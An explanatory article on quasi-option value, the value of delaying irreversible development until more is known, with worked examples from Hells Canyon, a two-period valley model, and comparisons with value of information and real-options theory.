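# Quasi-option value: irreversible choices when more will be known later

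## What problem was quasi-option value meant to solve?

Quasi-option value measures the benefit of delaying an irreversible choice until more is known. Suppose a government can flood a valley now or leave it alone for the time being, and in ten years it will know much more about what the valley is worth. Leaving the valley alone preserves the fishing and the scenery, and it also lets the government use what it learns to decide whether to flood the valley later. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, set out the idea in 1974 to address a gap in cost-benefit analysis, which governments use to add up a project's gains and losses in money.

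### Costing a dam in a wild valley

In an invented example, an electricity authority wants to dam a wild river valley. Construction would cost $150 million today, and the dam would then yield power worth $22.5 million a year, which we assume continues forever to keep the arithmetic simple. The authority cannot just add these sums, because money in hand can earn a return, so money that arrives later is worth less now. At 9 per cent a year, $100 due in one year is worth about $92 today, and $100 due in thirty years is worth about $7.50. Converting future sums into present ones is called discounting. The analyst divides a sum due in t years by (1 + i)^t, where i is the discount rate. A constant yearly sum that never ends has a present value equal to that sum divided by i. The power is therefore worth 22.5/0.09, or $250 million, and the dam is worth $100 million after subtracting the cost of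 construction.

The dam would also destroy something. If the valley stays wild, people will go on fishing and walking there, and the analyst counts what they would pay to do so as a benefit that the dam forgoes. Nobody knows how large it will be. Say that two outcomes are equally likely: visitors come to value the valley at $14.4 million a year, or at only $1.8 million. Discounted, those are worth $160 million and $20 million. The expected value is the average of the possibilities, each weighted by its probability, here $90 million. The net present value (NPV) of the dam is its expected discounted benefits minus its costs, compared with never building:

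NPV = Σ E[Bₜ − Cₜ] / (1 + i)^t

B and C are the benefits and costs, including lost recreation, in year t, and E is the average over possible outcomes. Here the NPV is 100 − 90, or $10 million. The usual rule is to build when the NPV is positive, so the authority builds.

An authority that follows this rule is risk-neutral. It regards an even chance of $160 million or $20 million as being as good as $90 million for certain. A risk-averse person would accept less than $90 million in place of the gamble. Economists often assume that governments are risk-neutral because a government can spread a loss over many taxpayers.

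The dam is also an irreversible choice, meaning one that people cannot undo later, or could undo only at a prohibitive cost. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is in some sense irreversible, because time runs one way. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, look instead at whether anyone can repair the consequences. In their example, Congress could repeal the law that protects the geysers in Yellowstone National Park and let a company use the hot water to generate electricity, but once the company had drawn down the underground pressure, no law could bring the geysers back. Removing a dam does not restore a valley either, because sediment has settled on the bottom and the soaked banks may have slid into the reservoir, so different plants and animals would move in. A manufacturer who builds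 too large a factory also cannot recover the money, but that mistake is usually small for the economy as a whole.

In the NPV formula, irreversibility appears only as a loss that goes on forever. Quasi-option value addresses whether that is enough, a problem economists came to through the case of a real canyon.

### Krutilla and Hells Canyon

For a long time, economists left the recreation and scenery of a wild valley out of the costs of developing it, including John Krutilla of the research institute Resources for the Future. His 1958 book on river development, written with Otto Eckstein, treated the beauty of a wilderness as separate from economic efficiency. Banzhaf (2016), in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, describes how Krutilla changed his mind. In "Conservation Reconsidered" (1967), Krutilla argued that the continued existence of a unique landscape is part of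 the "real income of many individuals", including people who may never go there. Destroying it is therefore one of the economic costs of development.

Krutilla gave two reasons to expect that ordinary analysis would undercount this cost. First, a society that preserves a valley can still develop it later, but development is permanent. Second, engineers keep finding substitutes for timber, ore and falling water, but they cannot manufacture another canyon, and he expected demand for wild places to grow. In a short magazine article of the same year, Krutilla (1967) added that if officials consider each site separately and follow the majority's taste each time, they will use up the rare landscapes one by one without ever having decided to.

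A lawsuit gave Krutilla the chance to put numbers on the argument. Hells Canyon, on the Snake River in the north-western United States, is the deepest gorge in North America. A consortium of private utilities wanted to build a hydroelectric dam there, at High Mountain Sheep, and the Federal Power Commission, which licensed such projects, approved the plan. The Secretary of the Interior sued. In 1967 the Supreme Court sent the case back and told the commission to consider whether any dam at all was in the public interest. The Court also said the commission had neglected the question of whether it would be better to delay construction than to build at once. Krutilla testified before the commission in 1969, and the analysis was published three years later.

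Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, describe an area of fixed size, part of it preserved and part developed. A planner can spend money to turn preserved land into developed land. The spending can be zero but never negative, and this constraint is the model's only source of irreversibility. The planner chooses the path of development over time that maximizes the present value of expected benefits from both parts, less the spending.

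Without the inequality, the planner could return developed land to the wild at any time, and so would look only at the current year and develop land until a little more would cost as much as it brought in. With the inequality, the planner must stop earlier if that ideal amount is going to fall in the near future, because land developed now will still be developed after the ideal amount has fallen. It can therefore be right to refuse a project even when its current benefits exceed its current costs. Fisher and colleagues allow that some land may slowly revert to the wild, but this helps the planner little if the land reverts more slowly than the ideal amount falls.

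For Hells Canyon, their main assumption was that the benefits of development fall over time and those of preservation rise. The benefit of a hydroelectric dam is the money it saves compared with the next cheapest source of power. A dam lasts for generations, and the saving shrinks as engineers replace the competing power stations with better ones. Meanwhile, population, incomes and education were all growing, which increased the number of people who wanted to visit a wilderness and the amount each would pay. Under this assumption, the case for the dam is strongest at the start and weakens every year, so the planner gains nothing by waiting and should build it "immediately, if at all".

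The decision therefore depended on which of the two totals was larger. Fisher and colleagues could not put a price on everything in the canyon, such as its rare material for scientific research, so they calculated how large the preservation benefit would have to be in the first year to make the totals equal. With a discount rate of 9 per cent and their middle values for the rest, the answer was $80,122. An estimate based on studies supplied by state fish and game agencies, working with the Forest Service, put the actual benefit at $895,000. Anglers accounted for $420,000 of this, at 84,000 visitor days worth $5 each, and hunters for the rest. A conventional analyst would have compared the $895,000 with the dam's annual benefit of $2.9 million and recommended building, but the new method favoured preservation because the estimate was about eleven times the required $80,122.

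Nearly all of that reversal comes from the trends in technology and demand. Technical progress roughly halved the net value of the dam, to $13.8 million. Growth in demand had a larger effect. The calculation started with visits growing at 10 per cent a year and willingness to pay at 5 per cent, a combined rate above the discount rate. Dividing $13.8 million by $80,122 shows that each dollar of first-year benefit added about $172 in present value, compared with about $11 if the benefit never grew. Had recreation in the canyon stayed at $895,000 a year for ever, it would have been worth $9.9 million, less than the dam.

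The authors tested their figures. They let growth slow over time, capped visitor numbers after twenty years, and checked that the implied price of a visit in the final year was no more unusual, relative to income, than a fee of about $10 was when they wrote. At the 9 per cent rate, the highest first-year benefit that any of their combinations required was $147,422, a sixth of the estimate. But every combination assumed that demand would grow fast at the start. The case for preserving Hells Canyon rested on a reasonable forecast, which the authors treated as if the planner would never get a better one.

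The 1972 model could be used to answer the Court's question about deferral only on the assumption that nothing new would come to light in the meantime. Its planner settles the whole future path on the first day, using expected benefits, which are averages over what might happen. Fisher and colleagues do note that a society which has kept the canyon can change its mind if "unanticipated" developments occur, for instance if energy stops getting cheaper. But a surprise of that kind cannot affect the original choice, because nobody allowed for it. A planner who expects to know more in ten years, without knowing what the news will be, might have a reason to wait that doesn't depend on any trend.

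### Weisbrod's option value

Economists already had a concept, option value, that could seem to fill this gap. Weisbrod introduced it in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* (1964) for goods that people buy rarely and unpredictably, and Krutilla drew on it in 1967. Weisbrod thought that someone unsure whether they would ever want to visit a wild valley would be "willing to pay something for the option to consume the commodity in the future". A park that could not cover its costs from entrance fees might therefore still be worth keeping.

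Zeckhauser (1969), in *Resource Allocation with Probabilistic Individual Preferences*, disputed this. If the seller will charge each visitor the most they would pay, a visit brings the visitor no net gain, and the right to make one is worth nothing in advance. Zeckhauser argued that people may instead pay for relief from risk. He imagined a hundred households, each with a house worth $10,000 and another $10,000 in savings. One house burns down every year, and a fire engine would prevent it. The expected loss is $100 per household. Households whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their wealth, a standard form of risk aversion, would each pay $138 for the engine, including $38 to avoid the risk. A risk-neutral household would pay only $100. The extra payment also depends on the alternatives. Renting the engine costs $120 per household, so the households would rather share the fire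 losses through an insurance pool, at $100 each, if they can set one up cheaply.

Zeckhauser called the whole $138 the option value. In later usage, which Graham-Tomasi sets out, the option price is the most a person would pay, whatever happens, to keep a good available. Option value is the option price minus the expected consumer surplus, which is the average gain the person would get from using the good. In the fire example, the option value is $38.

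Option value can also be negative. Imagine a man who next year will have either $20,000 or $10,000, with equal chances. He will visit the valley only if he has the higher amount, and the trip would then be worth $2,000 more to him than it costs, so his expected surplus is $1,000. If he has the same attitude to risk as Zeckhauser's households, he would pay at most about $638 in advance to keep the valley open, which makes his option value about minus $362. He has to pay the fee in either case, and it is hardest to bear if he turns out poor, when the valley is of no use to him. Preservation therefore adds to his risk. Fisher and Krutilla give a simpler reason why the sign can go either way: a valley without a dam may bring floods or power failures. Cicchetti and Freeman concluded in 1971 that option value is never negative, and Schmalensee concluded in 1972 that it can have either sign. Anderson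 (1980) reconciled the two results in *A note on option value and the expected value of consumer's surplus*.

Quasi-option value, by contrast, arises because the planner will know more later and can still act on that knowledge if the valley is intact. It does not depend on risk aversion, so even a risk-neutral planner has reason to count it. In the standard model it cannot be negative. The names are easy to confuse, and Fisher and Krutilla themselves call quasi-option value simply "option value".

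The electricity authority can therefore set risk aversion aside, but a problem remains. Its $90 million value for the wild valley is an average of two possible values. The valley will turn out to be worth either $160 million, which would make the dam a bad mistake, or $20 million, which would make it an excellent investment. If the authority builds today, it will learn which is true too late to change its decision. Quasi-option value was meant to address whether replacing uncertain benefits with their averages biases a decision that nobody can undo.

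## What did Arrow, Fisher and Henry show in 1974?

Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that a planner who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages will develop wild land too readily if development is irreversible and better information is on its way. The argument needs only two periods, the present and the future. It is easiest to follow with a new valley, rounder numbers than the dam's, and no discounting.

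### A valley in two periods

A planner can develop the valley now, or preserve it and decide again in the next period. Development is permanent. It brings in $10 million in the first period and $50 million in the second, so developing now is worth $60 million and developing later is worth $50 million. The planner knows these figures but does not know the value of keeping the valley wild for good, which is $100 million with probability 0.4 and $10 million with probability 0.6, or $46 million on average. For simplicity, all of that value falls in the second period.

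A planner who must decide now or never compares 60 from development with 46 from preservation, and develops. But this planner can wait, because a valley left wild in the first period can still be developed in the second. Suppose first that the planner learns nothing new by waiting. In the second period the planner will still expect 46 from the wild valley and 50 from development, and will develop. Waiting is therefore worth 50, which is less than the 60 from developing now, because the planner gives up the first period's 10 and gets nothing in return.

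Now suppose the planner will learn the valley's true value before the second choice. If it is 100, the planner will keep the valley wild. If it is 10, the planner will develop and get 50. The expected value of waiting is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50, or 70. That is more than 60, so the planner should wait.

| What the planner can do | Develop now | Preserve now |
|---|---|---|
| Decide now or never | 60 | 46 |
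| Develop later, but learn nothing first | 60 | 50 |
| Develop later, after learning the valley's value | 60 | 70 |

Quasi-option value (QOV) is the difference between the last two figures in the right-hand column, 70 − 50 = 20. The planner loses 10 in benefits by waiting, so the net gain from waiting is 10.

The 20 is the expected loss that the news prevents. Without the news, a planner who waited would develop in the second period and, with probability 0.4, destroy a valley worth 100 to gain 50. The expected loss is therefore 0.4 × 50 = 20. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, describes the same quantity from the developer's side, as the expected loss from an irreversible decision, counting only the cases in which the decision maker would later want to reverse it.

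The answer depends on what one compares waiting with. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, draws a similar choice as a decision tree but compares waiting with preserving the valley for good. His definition would give 70 − 46, or 24. Of that, 4 comes from the chance to develop later, which the planner would have even without learning anything.

### Why the result holds in general

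Write P for the second-period value of a preserved valley and D for the second-period value of a developed one. Either may be uncertain. A planner who learns nothing has to pick one use for every possible outcome, and so gets the larger of the two averages. A planner who learns first can pick the better use in each outcome, and so gets the average of the larger values. With E for the average over outcomes, as before:

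QOV = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

This can never be negative. In any single outcome, the larger of P and D is at least as large as P. The same is true on average over all outcomes, so E[max(P, D)] is at least E[P]. By the same reasoning it is at least E[D], so it is at least as large as the higher of the two averages. In the valley, 70 exceeds both 46 and 50. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, derive the result from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. Intuitively, a planner who receives news can always ignore it, and will then do as well as a planner who never received any.

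QOV is zero when no possible news would change the choice. If the wild valley could be worth only 40 or 10, the planner would develop it in either case, so finding out which figure was right would be worth nothing. QOV is also zero if the planner will never find out. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* says of ignorance in general that if nobody can resolve it, "there is nothing to be gained by delay".

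So far the proof shows only that learning makes waiting more valuable. Learning favours preservation because it doesn't help a planner who has already developed the valley. Developing now is worth 60 whether or not the planner later learns what the valley was worth, because there would be no choice left to make.

Irreversibility creates this asymmetry. If the planner could fully restore a developed valley to the wild at no cost, the planner could develop at once, collect 10, learn the valley's value and then pick the better use. That would be worth 10 + 70, or 80, against 70 for waiting. The information would be as useful as before, but equally useful after either choice, so it would give no reason to wait. Dasgupta (2017) explains in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics* that full reversibility splits the problem into two separate ones, so the planner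 can decide today by looking only at today's benefits.

All of this holds for a risk-neutral planner, because the 70 is an ordinary average. Such a planner even gains if the valley's value becomes more uncertain. Suppose the wild valley were worth either 115 or nothing, with the same probabilities as before. Its average value would still be 46, but waiting would now be worth 0.4 × 115 + 0.6 × 50, or 76, and QOV would rise from 20 to 26. The planner gains from the higher top value but doesn't lose from the lower bottom one, because developing the valley would still yield 50. If the wild valley were certain to be worth 46, QOV would be zero.

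Fisher and Hanemann point out that an analyst may also measure the benefits in utility, or satisfaction, instead of money. The same algebra then applies to a risk-averse planner.

### Arrow and Fisher's formulation

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, started from a complaint by the economist Allen Kneese that the studies of pollution damage he had reviewed treated a matter of probability as if it were certain. Arrow and Fisher asked what uncertainty about environmental costs implies for the activity that causes them. They concluded that in "certain important cases" uncertainty reduces the net benefits of the activity, and that an efficient policy will then generally restrict the activity to some extent. According to Dasgupta, their immediate inspiration was Krutilla's 1967 plea for the protection of natural beauty.

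Dasgupta restates their model for a piece of forest. Let b be the net benefit of developing in the first period. Let p be the probability that the forest will turn out to be more valuable wild, and L the amount by which it will then be more valuable. Dasgupta assumes that development is the better use on average in the second period, as it is in the valley, where the averages are 50 and 46. If r is the discount rate, the planner should develop now only if

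b > pL / (1 + r)

Dasgupta calls this a "stiffer condition" because, without learning, the planner would develop whenever b was above zero. The term on the right is the QOV. For the valley, b is 10, p is 0.4, L is 50 and r is zero. The planner would need a first-period benefit above 20 but has only 10. At a discount rate of 10 per cent between the two periods, the required benefit would fall to about 18.

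Arrow and Fisher described the effect, in words that Graham-Tomasi quotes, as "a reduction in net benefits from development". The prospect of news does not change what the developed valley will earn, but it reduces the advantage of developing now over waiting. Developing now is worth 10 more than waiting if the planner will learn nothing (60 against 50), but 10 less if the planner will learn the truth (60 against 70). The reduction is 20, equal to the gain to waiting.

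In 1975, Krutilla and Fisher described QOV another way, as an adjustment that would lead a planner who ignores learning to the right decision. Graham-Tomasi compares this adjustment to a tax. A charge of 20 for developing now would reduce the value of developing to 40, so the planner would wait, even while believing that waiting was worth only 50. Graham-Tomasi proposes calling this charge a "quasi-option tax" to distinguish it from QOV. The two are equal when the planner must develop the whole valley or none of it. They can differ when the planner can develop part of it, because the tax then has to correct the decision about the last hectare, while QOV measures the gain on the whole valley.

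Fisher (1997) recalls in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that he and Arrow added the word "quasi" to prevent confusion with the earlier idea of option value.

Dasgupta names Weisbrod and a 1962 paper by Marschak and Nelson as precursors of the idea, and Henry's work as a parallel contribution. In his view, Arrow and Fisher's paper stood out for its simplicity.

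### Henry's forests and the argument against averages

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, had in mind a planned ring road around Paris. Planners had to decide whether to preserve or destroy public forests in its way. The choice has the same structure as the one about the valley, since nobody can restore an old forest within any period that matters to road planning.

Henry concluded that a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its expected value will make irreversible decisions more often than is optimal, even if the planner is risk-neutral. Henry called this the "irreversibility effect". Using expected values works in many other problems. For example, a risk-neutral planner who must settle everything today loses nothing by it. It fails when the planner will be able to choose again with better information, because choosing the best option in each case yields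 more on average than committing now to the option that is best on average.

The valley example shows why a planner who ignores learning errs only by developing too much. If the second-period values stay the same and the first-period benefit varies, a planner who uses averages will approve every project with a first-period benefit above zero, while one who allows for learning will approve only those above 20. They disagree only about the projects in between, which the first planner wrongly develops. Mäler gives the same result in general form: whenever it is right to preserve without the prospect of information, it is also right to preserve with it, and in some other cases preservation is right only because of that prospect.

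Fisher writes that replacing uncertain benefits with their expected value may seem irrational, but that this has not stopped "generations of benefit/cost analysts", including himself, from doing it. The Hells Canyon study, for example, used this shortcut.

Henry published a second article on the subject in the same year, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974), in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

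### A higher bar for development

Developing at once can still be the right choice. The planner has to weigh QOV against the benefits of acting now, which can be larger. If developing the valley brought in 25 in the first period instead of 10, developing now would be worth 75, while waiting would still be worth 70 and QOV would still be 20. The planner should then develop at once, despite the 0.4 chance of destroying a valley worth 100, because waiting would mean giving up 25 for information worth 20.

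Fisher and Hanemann worked through a partly real, partly invented case. A search in the Sierra de Manantlán, a remote mountain region of Mexico, had turned up a wild relative of maize that grows back every year without replanting. Breeders hoped to cross it with ordinary maize to produce a cheaper crop. Fisher and Hanemann asked what the land would have been worth to a planner who did not yet know whether breeders would succeed. They assumed that preserving the habitat had a one-in-four chance of bringing some benefit, up to $6.82 billion. The average benefit was $0.763 billion. Developing the land had a 90 per cent chance of paying off and an average future benefit of $3.111 billion, about four times as much.

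A planner who compared only those averages would see no reason to preserve the land for the future. Yet QOV was $0.328 billion, because the wild plant might prove more valuable than whatever replaced it. Fisher and Hanemann concluded that a planner should develop only if the current benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion. A planner who ignored the prospect of learning would develop for any excess. These figures depend on assumed probabilities, so they illustrate the method and do not establish the value of the Mexican habitat. They do show that preservation can have a substantial QOV even when it looks much worse than development on average, and that a sufficiently profitable project can still justify development.

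### What the proof assumes

Arrow and Fisher assume that benefits are linear, meaning that each hectare adds as much as the one before. If one hectare is worth developing, they all are, so the planner develops either the whole area or none of it. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) describes the 1974 result as covering linear benefits or an all-or-nothing choice, even when waiting is costly. In practice, planners can often develop part of a valley, and the second half may add less than the first. Graham-Tomasi proved that in one model of this kind, a planner who expects to learn the truth will still develop less at first, but the result fails in other models.

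The loss must also be irreversible, although this can be a matter of degree. Suppose the planner could pay to restore the developed valley to its full value, and would do so only after learning that the wild valley was worth 100. If restoration cost 30, developing now would be worth 10 + 0.4 × (100 − 30) + 0.6 × 50, or 68, slightly less than the 70 from waiting. If it cost 20, developing now would be worth 72, and the planner should develop. The two choices are equally good at a cost of 25. At 50 or more, restoration would never bring a gain, so the planner might as well treat the loss as permanent.

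Another assumption, which Fisher and Hanemann call "very important", is that what the planner learns does not depend on whether the planner has developed. They defend it for the kind of uncertainty they have in mind, such as whether a wild plant has medical or agricultural uses. People discover this by studying the plant, and clearing its habitat would teach them nothing about it. The assumption is much less natural when people can find out how something works only by trying it.

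In the simplest version the information is also complete, since the planner learns the valley's exact value. Less reliable information is worth less. Suppose that the planner will instead receive a report that says whether the valley's value is high or low, and that the report is right four times in five whichever is true. The planner will preserve the valley after a report of a high value and develop it after a report of a low one. Waiting is then worth 61.2, made up as follows:

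- 32 from valleys worth 100 that the report identifies correctly (0.4 × 0.8 × 100)
- 1.2 from valleys worth 10 that the planner preserves by mistake (0.6 × 0.2 × 10)
- 28 from development in the remaining cases (0.56 × 50)

QOV falls from 20 to 11.2, and waiting is worth only 1.2 more than developing now. If the report were right seven times in ten, waiting would be worth 56.8 and the planner should develop at once. QOV would still be positive, at 6.8, but less than the 10 lost by waiting. Whether to wait therefore depends on how much more the planner expects to know later.

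Finally, the model has a single decision maker. The same planner gives up 10 today, later learns the valley's value and acts on it, and keeps the same view of what counts as a good outcome. If a successor were going to develop the valley regardless of what was learned, waiting would be worth only 50, and today's planner would do better to develop it now.

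## How does it differ from the value of information and from real-options value?

Quasi-option value (QOV) is what new information is worth to a planner who has already decided not to develop yet. This makes it a kind of value of information, but not the kind decision theorists usually mean. It also differs from real-options value, which economists use for business investment. In the valley example, QOV is 20 and the other two measures are 10 each. A planner who confuses them can pay too much for research or develop too early.

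### What news is worth before the choice

The value of information is how much the expected value of a whole decision problem rises when information will arrive before the later choice. In *Information, Option, and Existence Value* (1979), Conrad called it a "more fundamental concept" to which option value relates. In *Quasi-Option Value and the Expected Value of Information* (1980), he equated QOV with the value of information.

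The valley example shows why the value of information and QOV are not the same. A planner who expects news will wait, with an expected value of 70, and one who expects none will develop at once and get 60. The prospect of news therefore adds 10 to the value of the whole problem, which is half of the QOV of 20. A planner who spent 15 on a survey because QOV was 20 would end up with an expected 55, less than the 60 from developing at once without the survey.

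Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguished QOV from the ordinary value of information: only QOV is conditional on not developing now. Fisher and Hanemann suggest measuring QOV by asking a planner how much they would pay for information that will arrive before their next choice, assuming they do not develop now. In the valley, the answer is 20 with that assumption and 10 without it.

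They also show that QOV can never be smaller than the value of information. How the two compare depends on what the planner would do in each case, which we can see by changing the first-period benefit of development:

- If development would lose 5 in the first period, perhaps because construction takes up the whole period, the planner would wait with or without the prospect of news. News raises the expected result from 50 to 70, so both measures are 20.
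- If development would bring in 10, as in the original example, the prospect of news changes the decision from developing to waiting. The value of information is 10.
- If development would bring in 25, the planner would develop at once in either case, so the value of information is zero, although QOV is still 20.

No other case can arise, because a planner who would wait without the prospect of news will also wait with it. Hanemann adds that some of these conclusions need modifying when the planner can develop any share of the land.

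### Investment as an option

Economists who study business investment reached a similar idea through finance. A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that can build a factory now or later is in much the same position, since it can choose to pay the construction cost and receive an asset whose value goes up and down. Economists call this kind of opportunity a real option.

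Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At a 10 per cent interest rate, a factory built today is worth $1,100 on average, so its NPV is $300.

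If the firm waits a year, it will build only if the price has risen. The factory will then be worth $1,650, for a profit of $850. A 50% chance of that profit, discounted for a year, is worth $386. Building today would earn only $300, so the firm should wait, and being able to wait is worth the difference of $86. Pindyck also describes the $386 as a cost of building today, because a firm that builds gives up the right to build later. The full cost of the factory is then $1,186, more than the $1,100 it is worth today.

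The $386 value of the right to build does not depend on how the firm feels about risk. Next year the right will be worth either $850 or nothing. Suppose the firm also borrows 8.5 widgets and sells them, so that it must buy back the same number next year. Together, the two positions will be worth minus $425 whether the price rises or falls. Because the combination carries no risk, it must earn the ordinary rate of interest, which it does only if the right to build is worth $386 today.

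This calculation requires a market in widgets, or in something whose price moves with theirs. Nobody trades an asset whose price follows the value of a wild valley. An analyst can still compare the average results of acting and waiting, but Pindyck notes that there is no theory for choosing the correct discount rate without restrictive assumptions about people's attitudes to risk.

In the widget example all the news arrives at once. McDonald and Siegel (1986) instead studied a firm that can pay a fixed cost I at any time for a project whose value V keeps changing at random. The firm always knows the project's current value but never its future value. Dixit and Pindyck later brought this approach to a wide audience in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In the model, the firm should wait until V reaches a threshold V*, and then invest:

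V* = I × b / (b − 1)

To see where this comes from, suppose V is still below the threshold. The firm will gain V* − I when it invests, but it has to wait for that gain. The right to invest is worth

(V* − I) × (V / V*)^b

The second factor is less than one and discounts the gain for the expected delay. A higher threshold gives a larger gain after a longer delay, and the formula for V* picks the threshold at which the product is largest. The exponent b is the percentage by which the right to invest gains value when the project's value rises by 1 per cent. It is always above 1, and it is given by

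b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}

Here r is the interest rate. The volatility σ is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in the project's value. The payout rate δ can stand for the finished project's yearly earnings as a share of its value. The firm misses those earnings while it waits, so δ measures the cost of waiting.

In Pindyck's main case, the interest and payout rates are both 4 per cent and volatility is 20 per cent. Then b = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 0.08/0.04) = 2, so the threshold value V* is twice the cost I. A firm should not build a factory that costs $100 million until the factory would be worth $200 million. If it would be worth $150 million, building now would yield a profit of $50 million, but the right to build later is worth $56 million.

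The table keeps the interest rate at 4 per cent and changes the other two rates.

| Volatility | Payout rate | b | Required value, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 4% | 1.57 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 4% | 1.37 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 8% | 3.56 | 1.4 |

Pindyck considers a volatility of 20 or 30 per cent conservative for many projects. In the first three rows, the whole gap between value and cost comes from uncertainty. When the interest and payout rates are equal, a risk-neutral firm expects the project's value to stay the same on average, and without volatility it would invest as soon as V exceeded I. The last row shows the effect of a higher cost of waiting. With a very high payout rate, the firm must in effect invest now or never, and the usual NPV rule applies. With a payout rate of zero, it would lose nothing by waiting and would never invest.

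Greater volatility makes rights to invest more valuable but leads firms to use fewer of them. In the mid-1980s, oil prices fell and also seemed harder to predict. Pindyck thinks the added uncertainty helps to explain why oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing oil fields.

### Why only bad news makes waiting worthwhile

Higher volatility means larger good surprises as well as larger bad ones, so it might seem that a firm waits partly in the hope of good news. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, showed that good news plays no part. A firm should make an irreversible investment now only if

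cost of delay > probability that news will reveal a mistake × expected size of the mistake

The prospect of good news about the project is no reason to wait, because a firm that has already invested benefits from it too. Suppose the price of a widget might rise to $300 instead of $150. The NPV of building today rises from $300 to $1,050 and the value of waiting from $386 to $1,136, so waiting is still better by $86.

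In the valley, the cost of delay is 10 and the expected loss from a mistake is 20, so the planner should wait. Bad news about development is news that the wild valley is worth more, which is why QOV rose in the earlier example when the valley's higher possible value went from 100 to 115.

A large NPV is therefore not enough to justify acting at once. Bernanke points out that it can be right to make an investment with a small positive NPV while postponing one with an arbitrarily large NPV. The rule applies even to an investor who enjoys risk, so it does not depend on risk aversion. It relies on Bernanke's assumption that delay costs the same whatever the news turns out to be. If waiting also postpones the gains from a good outcome, a better outcome raises the cost of delay and becomes a reason to act sooner.

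Bernanke used the rule to explain why investment rises and falls so sharply over the business cycle. He imagined a country that imports energy, just after the exporting countries have formed a cartel. Investors can build machines that use a lot of energy, which will do best if the cartel collapses, or machines that save energy, which will do best if it lasts. Either kind would earn something from the start, while idle resources earn nothing, but risk-neutral investors may build neither until they have a better idea of whether the cartel will survive. When the uncertainty ends, they invest everything they have saved.

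### Are the two option values the same?

The Dixit-Pindyck option value is the best value attainable when one can act now or wait and learn, minus the best value attainable when one must act now or never. For the widget factory it is the $86 calculated above. QOV is larger, at about $114. If the firm waited a year but learned nothing, it would expect the same $300 a year later, worth $272.70 today. Waiting and learning is worth $386.40, and QOV is the difference between the two.

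Fisher nevertheless argued that the two values are formally equivalent. He wanted to give environmental economists a "license" to adapt the much larger set of results on investment and financial options. In Dixit and Pindyck's model, a firm that must decide now or never, and decides against investing, gets nothing. Fisher replaced this zero with the value of leaving land wild for one period and then choosing again without new information. He subtracted one formula from the other, cancelled the shared terms, and arrived at the formula for QOV.

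Mensink and Requate (2003) rejected the proof in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, because a planner who must decide now or never cannot choose again later. In the valley example, that planner compares 60 from development with 46 from permanent preservation, and Fisher's substitution would wrongly replace the 46 with 50.

The cancellation also fails in the valley. Even with Fisher's substitution, the difference is max(60, 70) − max(60, 50), which is 10, not 20. He would get 20 only if the planner would wait with or without news. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, conclude that Fisher implicitly assumed this. They also criticize Mensink and Requate for considering only the opposite case, in which a planner without news would act at once. Fisher conceded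 in 2005 that the two values are equal only in special cases.

Mensink and Requate divide the Dixit-Pindyck value into QOV and a "pure postponement value", which is the gain or loss from waiting instead of acting now when no new information will arrive. For the valley this is 50 − 60, or −10. Adding it to the QOV of 20 gives the Dixit-Pindyck value of 10. If development brought in nothing in the first period, the postponement value would be zero and both option values would be 20.

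### A rule for acting now

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, derived a decision rule from the values of developing now, never developing, waiting without news and waiting with news. Call these V(now), V(never), V(wait) and V(learn). In the valley they are 60, 46, 50 and 70. Then:

- NPV = V(now) − V(never) = 14
- QOV = V(learn) − V(wait) = 20
- Simple option value (SOV) = V(wait) − V(never) = 4
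- Dixit-Pindyck option value = max[V(now), V(learn)] − max[V(now), V(never)] = 10

Simple option value (SOV) is the gain from being able to act later rather than never, when no new information is expected. In the valley, it is 4 because late development, at 50, is still better on average than permanent preservation.

The planner should develop now if V(now) exceeds V(learn). Subtracting V(never) from both values turns the left side into NPV. The right side becomes V(learn) − V(never), which is the sum of QOV and SOV, since V(wait) cancels when we add them. The rule is therefore to act now only if

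NPV > QOV + SOV

In the valley, the NPV of 14 is less than the sum of the QOV (20) and the SOV (4), so the planner should wait. Leaving out SOV can lead to the wrong decision. If development brought in 18 in the first period, its NPV would be 22. This is more than the QOV alone, so a planner who left out SOV would develop now, even though developing now would be worth 68 and waiting would be worth 70.

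The next table returns to the three first-period benefits used earlier.

| First-period benefit | NPV | QOV | SOV | Value of information | Dixit-Pindyck value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −1 | 20 | 4 | 20 | 24 | Wait |
| 10 | 14 | 20 | 4 | 10 | 10 | Wait |
| 25 | 29 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Develop now |

When waiting is best and NPV is positive, the Dixit-Pindyck value is QOV plus SOV, minus NPV. When NPV is negative, as in the top row, the Dixit-Pindyck value is QOV plus SOV. NPV isn't subtracted in this case because a planner who had to decide now or never would refuse to develop.

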